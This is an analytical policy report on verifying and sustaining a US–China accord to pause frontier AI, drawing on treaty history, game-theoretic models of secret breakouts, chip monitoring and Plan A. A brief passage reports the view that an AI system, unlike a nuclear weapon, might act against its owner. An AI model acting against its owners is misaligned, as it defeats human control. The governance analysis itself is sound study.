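The follower's window shrinks to the critical length at month 18.9, and after that the two states would not pay for enough monitoring to keep the pause going. Gan assumes that the leader's window, the time before a secret advance by the leader becomes decisive, stays at 12 months throughout.

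### What moves the date

The deadline exists because compute keeps growing. If the states also froze their compute and nothing else changed, the window would stay the same length and the pause would not become harder to police, but they would have less computing power for customers and safety research than in Gan's example. The date of the deadline depends heavily on the cost of monitoring, which Gan chose for illustration.

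| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Governments take two months to respond | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's window also shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |
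| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

The last row matters for the United States and China. Gan's follower relies so much on the leader's ideas that its own research matches what 1.7% of the leader's compute would support. China has about 20% of American compute by the UN panel's figures. In Gan's test closest to that ratio, the follower's research matches what about 18% of the leader's compute would support, and the pause can hold only until month 2.5. National totals are a rough guide to what a secret programme could use, but they suggest that 18.9 months is optimistic.

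Deterrence in the model is also weaker than the term suggests. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret breakout still has a 68% chance of succeeding, and states comply only because the possible gain does not justify the risk. A government that feared for its survival would want a rival's chance of success to be lower. To cut it to 10% at the start of the pause, each state would have to spend about 5.2 on monitoring, more than three times what it gains from restraint.

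Gan also makes the pause look harder to sustain by assuming that a breakout succeeds once the follower overtakes the paused leader. In his simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still reach the most advanced level of AI first, at month 39.6. The follower's breakout is therefore decisive only if even a temporary lead is dangerous.

The example is most useful as a warning about long pauses. The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. For a five-year pause, monitoring would have to become much cheaper over time, or some other change would have to preserve the time available to respond.

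A quick response also depends on politics. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids acting on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The history of the 1987 missile treaty gives this some support. The United States publicly accused Russia of a breach in July 2014 but did not leave the treaty until August 2019. In Gan's example, each month of delay ends the pause about four months sooner, so a five-year argument would make the inspections pointless.

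### Checking incident reports and checking a halt

| | Incident reports | A halt to development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What others must check | Whether companies reported serious failures | Whether anyone is training a stronger model |
| Main evidence | Victims, whistleblowers and company records | Chip accounts, inspections and interviews with researchers |
| Foreign access | Little or none | Continuous, and probably to military sites too |
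| Breaches the accord could survive | Quite a few | Almost none |
| What a cheat gains | It avoids embarrassment and keeps a secret | Possibly a decisive lead |

Barnett notes that comprehensive monitoring of training matters less for rules based on reporting. Outsiders can discover many incidents without entering a laboratory, as Hugging Face did in July. Checking compliance with a reporting duty would therefore be closer to the naval treaties of the 1920s than to START, since each state could rely mainly on what it learned by itself. Near misses inside a company would be the hardest to detect, so national authorities would need to protect whistleblowers and have the power to inspect company logs.

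Discovering a violation late would also do less harm under a duty to report incidents than under a halt. If China learned six months afterwards that an American company had hidden an incident, it would have missed a warning and lost some trust. A secret training programme discovered six months late during a halt might leave China little time to respond.

Scher and colleagues propose verifying a halt by initially giving inspectors continuous physical access to chips. Governments would also have to locate existing chips, track new ones and check compliance with restrictions on research. Most of the equipment that could make verification less intrusive is still being researched. Until it works, the United States and China would have to let each other's inspectors into their most valuable data centres or switch off many of their chips.

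## How states could be induced to join and stay

Inspectors can catch a member that cheats, but an accord also has to deal with countries that never join or that openly leave. These countries may end up better off than members that comply.

### The holdout's advantage

Suppose ten states can each restrain their AI developers. A state that does so loses 4 units of benefit, but the added safety is worth 1 unit to each of the ten states, including itself. If all ten take part, each gets 10 − 4 = 6. A state that stays out while the other nine take part gets 9 and loses nothing. Every state has this same incentive to stay out, so none takes part and each gets 0.

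The nine members could threaten to give up their restraint unless the tenth joined, but each would lose the 5 it still had if they carried out the threat. The economist Scott Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no outside authority can force states to join a treaty or comply with it, so the treaty has to make both worthwhile. Trade restrictions are one way to do this. The table shows the outcome if each member stops buying an outsider's AI products and the outsider loses 0.5 for each lost market.

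| Other states that have joined | Staying out, no trade penalty | Staying out, with trade penalty | Joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 6 |

With the penalty, a state does better by joining once more than six others have joined. Barrett describes this as a coordination game, in which each state wants to do what most others are doing. He adds that the underlying problem is still a prisoner's dilemma, because a member would like the benefits of membership without restraining itself. The example leaves out what members lose by giving up trade with the outsider.

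A halt to development gives some holdouts even more bargaining power. A single country with a frontier developer could destroy most of the benefit for everyone, including itself, by staying out. It therefore has a strong reason to join, but it can also demand large concessions for doing so.

### Trade bans and aid in the Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it gives up CFCs. The protocol could take effect only after ratification by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals, so the first members did not have to act alone.

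*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol (Ozone Secretariat) required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Later steps covered products containing CFCs, and members promised to discourage sales of CFC-making technology to non-members. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that this gave producers a reason to persuade their customers to join.

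A non-member could keep trading if it had supplied data showing that it met all the limits and the members agreed that it did. An AI accord would probably need a similar exception for Taiwan, because members would depend on its chips but China would not allow it to sign as a state.

*Article 5* of the Montreal Protocol let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the main ozone-depleting chemicals per person a year delay their cuts for ten years. It also acknowledged that their compliance would depend on money and technology from richer members. If a country reported that it had not received enough help, the other members could not start non-compliance proceedings against it while they considered the complaint.

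The Multilateral Fund pays for much of this help. By June 2026 it had approved about $4.5 billion for 10,584 projects in 144 countries, including training for customs officers and technicians, according to its *Pioneering environmental change*.

Only 46 countries ratified the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included the major producers, and every country had joined by 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. Members have phased out about 99% of the controlled substances. The ozone layer is expected to return to its pre-1980 state by about 2066 over Antarctica and by mid-century worldwide, according to a UN speech carried in EIN Presswire's *Protecting the ozone layer for people, nature and climate stability*.

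It is harder to tell how much of this the trade ban achieved, because the ban, the payments and better substitutes all arrived within a few years of each other. Duncan Brack's study of the trade rules concludes that they contributed significantly to attracting members, according to its publisher, Routledge. Barrett thinks the payments mainly shifted the problem to rich countries, which then had to be persuaded to keep paying poor countries to cut their emissions as well as to cut their own.

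That problem persists. In November 2026 members agreed to give the fund $695 million for 2027–2029, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). This is 28% less than the record $965 million for the previous three years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that the work would require $1.23–1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

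### Why CFCs were easier than AI

In 1987 American companies sold more than $500 million worth of CFCs, but equipment worth over $128 billion relied on them. Industry argued that no acceptable substitutes existed, but DuPont, the largest American producer, announced in October 1986 that alternatives could be on sale within five years with the right incentives. A company like DuPont could give up CFCs and sell their replacements. Case studies cited by the OECD later found that many American industries had replaced CFCs faster, at lower cost or with greater environmental benefits than expected.

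Whether there is a substitute for the AI that an accord restricts depends on the rule. A tested model is a very good substitute for an untested one, since customers can do the same things with it after a short wait. An accord on testing therefore has some chance of following the pattern of the ozone treaty. A halt to development offers no such substitute, because the more capable model is what companies want to sell and governments want to have.

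CFC production was also concentrated in a few companies, many of them in allied countries such as the United States, France, Germany and Japan. Frontier AI has few producers too, but the two most important countries are rivals, and cheaper training will add new producers. CFCs gave no state a decisive military advantage, and they were easier to stop at a border than software is.

Even the ozone treaties have trouble with monitoring. Scientists' measurements of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the Montreal Protocol now covers, do not match the emissions governments report. Scientists can detect such a gap by sampling the air, but no comparable method shows how many dangerous AI models have been trained.

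### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, relies more on an exchange than on trade penalties. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them. In return, Article IV promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits all parties, including the five recognised nuclear powers, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

The bargain has worked very well by one measure, the number of countries with nuclear weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Today nine do. The treaty is only part of the reason, because many countries that could have built a bomb also had American protection.

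Countries without nuclear weapons complain that they kept their promise and the nuclear powers did not. The nuclear powers can point to a fall in the world's stockpile from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But nearly six decades after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, none of its five nuclear powers has disarmed, China is adding warheads, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. The disarmament pledge in Article VI sets no deadline or number of warheads, so a breach is very difficult to prove.

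The countries without nuclear weapons also gave up much of their leverage in 1995, when the treaty's members extended its original 25-year term indefinitely. After that, these countries could no longer threaten to let it lapse. Many of them later supported a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) counts 95 signatories to that treaty, none with nuclear weapons.

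The reward for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, access to civilian nuclear technology, has also weakened as an incentive. India never joined and tested nuclear weapons, but in 2008 the main supplier countries, at American urging, agreed to sell it civilian nuclear technology. The exception had strategic advantages for the United States, but it also showed that a sufficiently important country could get the reward without joining.

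### What an AI accord could offer

An AI accord could offer similar benefits, but it should specify their amounts and dates. A promise of "wider access to AI" would be as hard to enforce as Article VI, while a promise of a certain number of chip-hours each year would be easy to check.

| Offer | What a member gets | Can the supplier take it back? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | Its own computing power | Only by stopping future sales |
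| Shared computing | Time on chips in another country | Yes, immediately |
| Access to models | Use of the best systems, for example to repair software | Yes, immediately |
| Money and training | Staff and equipment for a national authority | Only future payments |
| A say in the rules | A vote, or a seat on a council | Not easily |

Benefits that the supplier can withdraw give a member a continuing reason to comply. But they also make members fear dependence, as Europeans did after losing Anthropic's models in June 2026. Suppliers could reduce that fear by promising notice and by letting a panel of members decide whether a breach had occurred, though using a panel would limit their power to punish quickly.

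The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes access to chips the main reward for joining. Members could generally buy chips from one another, as long as inspectors monitored their use. Sales of chipmaking equipment would face more scrutiny, because a country might join, build its own factories and then leave. Non-members could not buy chips, but at first they could rent monitored ones in member countries. If that did not put enough pressure on them, members could also cut off their access to rented chips and AI models.

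Aid on the scale of the ozone fund would buy little frontier computing. At 2025 prices, the fund's $695 million would buy roughly 22,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 0.1% of the number of frontier AI chips Epoch AI counted worldwide. But the same money could train many inspectors, whom most countries need more than they need a frontier model.

China would value looser chip controls more than training for its inspectors, though looser controls will matter less as it builds its own chip supply. The United States is harder to reward because it already has most of the chips and models. Its main gain would be confidence that China was also showing restraint.

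### Sanctions and sabotage

Sanctions and the trade restrictions that Trager and colleagues propose would both put far more pressure on small states than on the United States or China. Taiwan could put pressure on the United States by stopping chip sales to American companies, but it depends on the United States for its defence.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang, describes a harsher threat that could apply to great powers. The three call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would put a state's survival at risk whether or not the rival controlled it, so states would disable the project rather than wait for it to succeed. Governments that expect this would have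 little reason to start such a project.

The threat could begin with covert sabotage and escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says each side must also be able to see the other's projects and damage them. It cites the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's. These cases show that sabotage can delay a weapons programme, but Iran was much weaker than its attackers, and the Allies were already at war with Germany.

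One advantage of threatening sabotage rather than a return to racing is that the threat is easier to believe. A government that fears a race may not want to resume one, while sabotage would slow the dangerous project instead of adding another. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that deterrence would slow both sides down.

**Escalation.** The same paper, *Against racing to AGI*, warns that developers may protect their projects so well that cyberattacks and other sabotage stop working. Governments would then have only missiles left, and a missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. Even a cyberattack is risky, since the victim might not know whether it was a limited warning or the start of something bigger. The attacker might also not be a government, as was the case in the attack on Hugging Face.

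A training run that might produce superintelligence is harder to identify than a nuclear attack, because it looks much like any other large training run. Suppose that 2 of 100 large runs break an agreed limit, and that intelligence agencies catch 90% of the forbidden runs but wrongly raise an alarm over 5% of the permitted ones. They would raise about 1.8 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones. If every alarm led to an attack, nearly three in four attacks would hit a permitted project. Even destroying the right data centre might not help if someone had already copied the model elsewhere.

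Deterrence by sabotage also conflicts with inspection. An accord might require China to list its large data centres so that inspectors could visit them, but American planners could also use the list to choose targets. Each side would therefore want to hide and fortify its computers, which would make it harder for outsiders to detect cheating. The threat of sabotage may persist whether or not an agreement includes it, but making it the main penalty would probably make the rest of the accord harder to negotiate.

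Most of these remedies therefore work much better on some countries than on others.

| Remedy | Smaller state | United States or China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trade ban | Strong once its main markets have joined | Weak, because members would lose too much |
| Money and longer deadlines | Strong if donors keep paying | Little effect |
| Chips and computing | Strong | Some effect on China for now, little on the United States |
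| A say in the rules | Attractive | Probably essential |
| Sabotage | Hard to resist | Possible, but could lead to war |
| Restraint by rivals | Useful, but it can enjoy this from outside | The main reason to stay |

### Terms for leaving

States that cannot be forced to stay in an accord will care a great deal about the terms for leaving it. Arms treaties usually let a member withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty have endangered its "supreme interests".

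| Treaty | Term | Notice | How the exit terms worked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended in 1936 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years, with possible five-year extensions | 6 months | It expired in 2009 |
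| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | The parties extended it in 2021, days before it ran out, and it expired in 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then unlimited | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006 |

A fixed term did not stop Russia from suspending its participation in New START three years before the treaty was due to expire. A notice period also does not settle whether an exit is lawful, and many countries still do not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty banning nuclear weapons is stricter. It requires 12 months' notice, and a member in an armed conflict cannot leave until the conflict ends, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

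Finke found that none of the treaties he reviewed sets out the conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose and could end. An AI accord that limited training would need such conditions, because members would be giving up valuable technology for as long as the limits lasted. He rated seven possible conditions on four criteria. Accuracy means the condition reflects whether the danger has really fallen, even when companies try to manipulate it. Verifiability means everyone can tell when a state has met the condition. The other two criteria are how much freedom states keep and how well earlier treaties support the idea.

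| Option | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No condition for ending | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
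| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Decide the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and some options are open to abuse. A group that wanted the limits to continue could cause incidents on purpose. If a global project could not begin without a particular country, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to join. Progress in safety gets the best accuracy rating, but experts would have to agree on how much is enough. Scher and colleagues suggest that the safety field should have been solving safety problems for years, with a consensus that its methods work.

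Finke recommends limits that apply immediately and a new organisation that has five years to propose conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. He borrows the two stages from the ozone treaties, in which governments agreed in 1985 to cooperate on research and only two years later on what to restrict.

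A government that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposal until the five years were over. Continuing the limits unless all parties agreed to end them would prevent this, but would make Washington and Beijing less willing to sign. Five years is also longer than the pause can hold in Gan's main example (18.9 months), although Finke would cap training compute and allow other improvements. Annual reviews would at least let the two governments strengthen monitoring before it became too weak.

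Finke would also let any party leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members should be able to respond before an outsider overtakes them. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, but the United States and China would probably insist on one anyway.

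Longer notice of withdrawal protects the countries that stay but is worse for the country that leaves. Scher and colleagues propose a council that could cap yearly chip production, so that a country could not build up a large stock before leaving. In Gan's example, a follower needs 12 months to catch the leader when the pause begins. If the follower gave four months' notice and obeyed the rules until the notice ran out, the leader would have 16 months to prepare. If it cheated, the leader would have at most 12 months and might discover the programme too late. A legal way out may therefore be safer than a treaty so strict that an unhappy government decides to cheat.

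## Which agreement could come first

Governments could reach an AI accord by four main routes. The United States and China could agree first and open their agreement to other countries later, or a coalition of willing states could begin without them. The UN could negotiate a convention for all countries. Governments could also sign separate agreements on narrow subjects and combine them over time.

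| Route | First steps | Whose consent it needs | What it achieves if others stay out | Nearest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US–China core | The two exchange information on incidents and large data centres, then draft a common rule | The United States and China | Covers nearly all frontier developers, for now | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 |
| Willing coalition | Members set one testing and reporting rule for models sold to them | Its members | Protects their markets but does not stop training elsewhere | Landmine ban, 1997 |
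| UN convention | The General Assembly votes to start negotiations | A majority to start, and both leaders for a frontier rule to work | Sets a standard that others can cite | UN cybercrime convention, 2024 |
| Narrow agreements | Governments write down what they already accept | Only the parties to each one | Each is useful alone | Trade deals that led to the World Trade Organization, 1947–1995 |

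### How two rivals wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Washington presented a draft treaty in August 1965, and Moscow presented its own a month later. They disagreed mainly about a proposed NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and multinational crews. The American draft would have allowed the fleet, but the Soviet draft ruled it out because West Germans would have served in it.

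By the end of 1966 the United States had dropped the plan for the fleet. It then agreed with the Soviet Union that nuclear powers would not give nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts with the article on inspections left blank. West Germany, Italy and three smaller countries already had inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy body, and did not want others to replace them. In January 1968 the negotiators completed the article by letting a group of countries make one joint agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

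Countries without nuclear weapons got a stronger disarmament pledge and regular reviews. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4. China and France, which already had the bomb, joined only in 1992.

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty while American forces were fighting North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. They made progress by leaving the hardest article, on inspections, until last. Washington and Beijing could do the same by first agreeing which AI incidents to report and settling later how to check the reports.

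The 1968 treaty did not limit the American or Soviet arsenals, and the Soviet one kept growing until the mid-1980s. A US–China rule on frontier AI would restrict the two countries' own companies, which makes agreement harder. Another difference makes it easier. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, said that a nuclear weapon is very unlikely to act against its owner, while an AI system might. If the US and Chinese governments believe him about the danger, each has a reason to restrain itself that the United States and the Soviet Union lacked in 1968.

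Kerry and colleagues generally prefer many loosely linked forums, but they accept that limits on military AI must start with the United States and China. This approach fails if either country refuses.

### How the landmine ban went ahead without the great powers

In May 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban the weapons. That October Canada hosted a meeting in Ottawa of governments and campaigners sympathetic to a ban. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting everyone to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty that they had not yet negotiated. Austria drafted a text, and supporters of the ban negotiated the treaty outside the UN.

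Two rules kept the 1997 landmine treaty strict. Governments had to endorse a complete ban before they could take a full part in the final talks in Oslo, and decisions there could pass with a two-thirds majority, so no government had a veto. The United States joined late and asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea. The other governments would not accept them, and President Bill Clinton declined to sign. In December, 122 governments signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

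About 160 countries belong to the Ottawa treaty banning anti-personnel mines, even though some states that fear Russia recently left. Members have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and legal trade in them has almost stopped, even among countries outside the treaty. The Ottawa talks show that a deadline and a vote can produce a strict text in about a year if its supporters are willing to go ahead without the great powers.

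A country that clears its minefields protects its own farmers regardless of what Russia does. Norway or Canada would gain far less from giving up dangerous AI models, because their companies do not build them. The states behind the September leaders' call and the Paris appeal could still refuse to buy untested models. But a developer that stayed out of their markets could continue training, and its agents could still break into computers in those states.

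### A convention for everyone, or several small agreements

Negotiations slow down as more countries take part. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In the 1947 round, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months to cut them by 38% among 125 parties.

The UN voted in December 2019 to start work on a cybercrime convention and adopted it five years later, in December 2024. At that pace, an AI convention begun in early 2027 would be ready for signature in 2032 and would still need ratifications.

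Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, suggests saving time by having states agree only on preventing a global catastrophe caused by AI. The treaty would include oversight of the most advanced development, basic safety requirements and a plan for responding to a system that misbehaved. It would leave out human rights and other values that divide governments, and states could add optional protocols later. Large companies would take part in the treaty organisation alongside states.

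Leaving human rights out of the treaty would remove some arguments, but it would not settle the disagreement between the United States and China over who may inspect their laboratories. Some European parliaments might also reject a treaty that did not mention human rights.

Unlike the other routes, a convention can give countries outside the existing AI initiatives a part in writing the rules. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reports that in 2024 the UN counted seven leading international AI initiatives and found that only seven countries had joined all of them, while a hundred had joined none. Countries that helped write a rule may be more willing to apply it when a developer is looking for a country with lenient rules.

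Narrow agreements can begin much sooner. Washington and Beijing could put their understanding on military AI in writing, and the testing institutes could agree on one form for their reports. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals of this kind and reports that some researchers see non-binding steps as a way to prepare for firmer agreements.

Joining separate agreements into one is slower. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and a number of smaller deals took nearly half a century to grow into the World Trade Organization. Separate agreements can also work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, until governments amended it in 2016. Similarly, one AI agreement could promise poor countries open-weight models while another required developers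 to keep the same weights secret.

### One institution, many, or a network

The choice of route is partly a choice about institutions. Cihon and colleagues give three main arguments for and against a central AI body.

**A single body has more power.** The World Trade Organization is powerful enough that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with it. But Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it had American support and that its power may simply have been American power. An AI body without that support would have little power. Chesterman makes a similar criticism of Maas's later book, which uses the word "we" more than 400 times without explaining why the states and companies that hold power would act together.

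**A single body may also be slow and brittle.** It can fail all at once, whereas a group of institutions that do the same job collapses only if all of them do. If the institutions do different jobs, such as tracking chips, testing models and receiving incident reports, the loss of any one leaves a gap that the others cannot fill.

**An accord must choose between strict rules and wide membership.** Negotiators weakened the Paris Agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. The choice is less severe for frontier AI, because a strict rule binding just two countries would cover most of the danger. But those two countries are among the least willing to accept one.

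Cihon and colleagues conclude that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation and recommend watching whether existing institutions fill the gaps between them.

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) describe the alternative as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. They argue that AI raises several different problems, such as assessing the science, setting standards, sharing benefits and keeping the peace, that each needs an institution with different members, and that some work can start without a treaty. They also expect gaps, duplication and more rivalry between governments that set up competing bodies.

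Their case depends on the institutions dividing the work, and so far there is little sign that they do. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) cites a study of more than a hundred AI institutions that found only slight differences in what they do. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) makes the more fundamental objection that overlapping institutions suit commercial AI, while strategic AI develops inside rival military and technological blocs. This is a good reason to doubt that a regime complex could limit training. The objection would go too far if it meant that rival blocs cannot agree on anything, since Washington and Moscow agreed to limit their missiles during the Cold War.

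Kerry and colleagues take the internet as their model, since it has no central government and traffic can go around a broken link. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) draws further support from Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that managed water and fisheries without a single authority. But the internet does have a central point. Bayer notes that ICANN, which manages domain names, can make an address stop working, a power most international bodies lack. Ostrom's successful communities could usually see who was taking too much and penalise them. An AI network would need similar powers to enforce a limit, probably based on access to chips.

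The Council on Foreign Relations article goes furthest in accepting fragmentation. It predicts that useful rules will emerge where organisations use AI, and argues that summits may take a long time to deliver global governance. But it explicitly excludes chips and data centres. A hospital that refuses to buy a dangerous model also cannot stop a company from training one or a thief from copying it.

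Different obligations therefore suit different institutions. Networks can handle test methods and national rules on use, while a limit on training would need a core group made up of the US and China, with access to information about chips.

### Should governments act now or wait?

Governments also have to reach an agreement while they can still enforce it. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave them unable to restrain AI and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

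| Reversing it would be | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost impossible | 5 | More efficient training methods, or the release of a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread too widely to track, or an economy that depends on AI |
| Possible | 4 | Governments refuse inspections, or AI companies gain too much influence |

Diplomats spend much of their time on problems in the last row. A new president can accept inspectors whom the previous one rejected, but no government can undo the discovery of a better training method. Barnett also sees no clear point of no return, since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He would act early with measures that would not halt development: finding existing chips, making new ones report their location, and encouraging small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.

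He would also restrict exports of chipmaking equipment so that production stays in a few places. Like Amodei's chip controls, these restrictions could undermine the trust he wants Washington and Beijing to build.

The case for waiting starts with a dilemma described by the technology scholar David Collingridge. Rules are easy to change early, when nobody knows what the technology will do, and harder to change later, when its effects are known. Chesterman gives one example of regulating too early and one of regulating too late. American limits on stem-cell research in 2001 set the country back, while governments left social media unregulated for two decades and are now struggling with the harm.

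*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that the United States first build rules that work at home, so that it is ready for any brief opportunity to cooperate abroad. In Gan's model, a pause becomes harder to sustain with each month it lasts, so one that began too early might end before the most dangerous systems arrived.

Much depends on how burdensome the early step is. Suppose a government will know in two years whether it needs to restrain AI, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will. If it needs to restrain AI but can't, it suffers a loss of 50. Let C be the loss from taking the step, and c the chance that the government becomes unable to restrain AI in the meantime. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.1 × [(1 − c) × C + 50c].

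For chip tracking that costs 1, waiting costs 0.1 + 4.9c, so acting now is cheaper if c is above about 18%. For a halt that costs 20, waiting costs 2 + 3c, which is at most 5, so the government should wait. If it thought the chance of needing restraint was 50%, it should halt at once when c is above two thirds. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone can support tracking chips today and still oppose a halt.

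Governments may not get to choose when an agreement becomes possible. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the UN followed the Second World War, though he counts the quick action on the ozone layer as an exception. If he is right, it would be useful for governments to have a draft agreement, a list of chips and trained inspectors ready before an AI crisis.

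### Plan A as a worked schedule

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out a detailed timetable for a US–China agreement, called Plan A. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the two governments did not intervene.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race, then locate existing chips and take joint control of new ones |
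| Early 2030s | Companies train models in audited data centres, under a capability limit that both countries raise together |
| 2035 | Both pause when AI reaches the level of top human experts |
| 2035–2040 | Closely guarded AI systems help researchers learn how to make stronger ones safe |
| 2040 | Development of superintelligence resumes |

Each country would regulate its own companies, so Plan A is a networked accord with a two-member core. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the plan's material, other countries would later accept the rules in return for data centres, access to models and a share of the wealth. These countries would have little say in decisions.

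The plan also tries to avoid going too slowly. It projects that inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing chips and, according to Astral Codex Ten, estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. To discourage either side from breaking the agreement, Kokotajlo wants both sides to destroy the data centres built under it if it collapses. Otherwise they would resume the race with far more computing power than before. But a government that had just lost confidence in its rival would be very reluctant to destroy its own data centres.

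The 2029 start date is a weakness. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, which implies about an even chance that this will happen before the agreement. The monitoring equipment would also take one or two years to develop, so governments would need to start paying for it in 2027 or early 2028 to have it ready in 2029.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, even with good monitoring, it is unclear why a state would stay in the agreement as its leaders and relative power changed. The two sides would still have to trust the inspectors, the equipment and the people who settle disputes. He adds that the project's own assessment lists important parts of the verification system as not started or not on track.

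Plan A puts the chance that something like it is adopted at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it goes ahead. Together these figures imply a 4–17% chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress. That would give Congress a useful step to take before 2029.

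### Dates ahead

| Date | Event | What it could settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | Whether the US–China dialogue gets staff, a date or a written text |
| 10 January 2027 | The US–China trade truce expires | Whether the officials who run that dialogue keep meeting |
| 2027 | Britain chairs the G20 | Whether the group takes up common tests and incident reports |
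| 2027 | Full UN scientific assessment, and a second Global Dialogue in New York | Which risks most governments accept as real |
| 2027 | AI summit in Geneva | Whether the summits return to safety |
| November 2028 | US presidential election | Who could sign an agreement on Plan A's timetable |
| Late 2028 | Two-year mandate on autonomous weapons ends | Whether states start to negotiate binding rules |

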